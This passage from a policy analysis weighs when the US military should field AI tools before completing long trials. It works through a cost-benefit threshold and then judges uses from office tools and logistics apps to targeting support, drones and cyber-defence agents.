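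Changing one input at a time gives these thresholds:

| Change | Skipping pays if *q* × *h* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.26 |
| Skipping saves 1 month | 0.04 |
| Skipping saves 3 months | 0.13 |
| Skipping saves 12 months | 0.51 |
| Defect lasts 6 months | 1.0 |
| Defect lasts 12 months | 0.50 |
| Defect lasts 48 months | 0.13 |
| Chance of war is 1 per cent a year | 0.25 |
| Chance of war is 10 per cent a year | 0.27 |
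| Chance of war is 10 per cent in the first six months, then 3 per cent a year | 0.71 |

The yearly chance of war hardly affects the threshold, because a higher chance makes both the early tool and the hidden defect more important. When that chance is small, the threshold is roughly the time saved divided by the time the defect lasts. Officials who want to skip tests therefore need to show that war is especially likely soon, or that they can find defects quickly. In a war that has already begun, the threshold is about 1, so rough equipment such as the JSTARS radar aircraft could be worth sending.

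Officials can also run a test shorter than the full six months. Suppose the full trials would remove a 40 per cent chance of a serious defect, and the first month alone would remove 24 points of that by catching the obvious faults. Skipping the last five months is then worthwhile if the harm is less than about 1.3 times the gain. Skipping the first month as well is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about a fifth of the gain. A short test is therefore worth doing in many cases where a long one is not.

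### What the sum omits

Early fielding might prevent a war. If it cut by a tenth the chance of war during the six months saved, and avoiding a war were worth 20 times as much as having the tool in one, the threshold would roughly triple, to about three-quarters. Deterrence could therefore outweigh everything else in the calculation, but only if Chinese leaders knew about the tool, believed that it worked and changed their plans because of it. Getting one AI tool six months early seems very unlikely to have so large an effect. A force that trusted a faulty tool might also take risks that made war more likely.

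Using a tool can reveal defects sooner. If early use cut the life of a defect from 24 months to 12, the threshold would double. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes constant wartime updates to Ukraine's Delta battle-management software, but also warns that quick adoption can embed systems that nobody has vetted for security or reliability. In peacetime, when mistakes are harder to notice, a defect could easily last longer than 24 months.

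The calculation also leaves out peacetime drawbacks. If these exceeded 1.5 per cent of the wartime gain, they would cancel the benefit even if the tool had no wartime defects. An enemy that learned to exploit an untested system would reduce the benefit further.

### Which uses can go ahead

The answer varies a great deal with what the AI does. The judgements in this table are rough:

| Use | Harm from a hidden defect | How soon users notice | Possible edge over China | Field before long trials? |
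|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tools | Small | Hours or days | Small | Yes |
| Intelligence analysis | Moderate, sometimes severe | Days, or never | Moderate | Yes, with regular checks against the original sources |
| Targeting support | Severe | After a strike, if at all | Large if accurate | No |
| Single cheap drones | Small to moderate | Within a few flights | Large only in great numbers | Yes, after short trials |
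| Drone swarms | Severe | Perhaps only in battle | Large if they work | No |
| Cyber defence | Severe if agents have wide access | Minutes to months | Possibly large, but short-lived | Only with narrow permissions |

Office tools are the easiest case for fielding lightly tested AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said AI could cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, according to Fortune (2026). If users notice a defect within a week, the threshold in the calculation rises from about a quarter to about 26. These tools are useful but give little direct advantage in a war, and Chinese staff officers can use similar ones.

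Logistics is a good example of learning by putting software to use quickly. During the Iran war, the command that moves American troops and cargo put data scientists next to its operators and asked for a first version of each tool within 24 hours. The teams built about 33 apps in two weeks, Vincent reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026). One app summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. The operators knew the subject and sat beside the people who could fix the software, so they could deal with many errors on the spot.

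Another of those apps picked out the diplomatic cables that might affect flights and bases. This is closer to intelligence analysis, where the worst mistake is often an omission. A reader can check a claim in a summary but will not notice that the tool left out a cable. Models also make things up. In one test published in 2025, leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models that are given the documents should do much better, but analysts should still read a random sample of the originals every week and record what the tool missed.

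For targeting support, the risks of skipping tests clearly outweigh the benefits. Errors can kill civilians or friendly troops, and the military may never learn whether it destroyed the right building. Human review helps less than it seems to when a system makes thousands of recommendations. Kane and Chaudhry cite a report in the magazine +972 about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked about 37,000 Gazans as possible militants. Officers thought roughly one in ten was a mistake, which would mean some 3,700 people, and reviewers spent around 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. The Pentagon could compare a targeting tool with human analysts on secret data, as the 18th Airborne Corps did in 2024, and repeat the comparison with each new model.

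Cheap drones can go into service after short trials because units can afford to lose some. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, "we simply stop using it." The United States fielded LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, in combat less than a year after signing the contract. In Ukraine, AI that steers drones through the last part of their flight has raised the share that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The Pentagon now runs competitions, called Gauntlets, before it buys small drones in bulk. It plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

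Even a short trial has to include the conditions that matter. Replicator fielded Switchblade drones quickly, but their early tests had not prepared them for the heavy jamming in Ukraine. Swarms need longer trials because one software fault can affect every drone at once, and because the drones must share the air with friendly aircraft and artillery. In January 2026 the head of a Ukrainian company that makes drone autonomy software called the state of swarming "overstated".

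A short lead could matter most in cyber operations. Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire network protection team of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The Army also wants agents that read its network sensors and act against intruders automatically. But an official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) worried that if the agents were vulnerable, an enemy could attack them and leave the network more exposed. The Army could let new agents watch a network and suggest actions from the first day, but let them act alone only after testing them against skilled attackers on a copy of the network.
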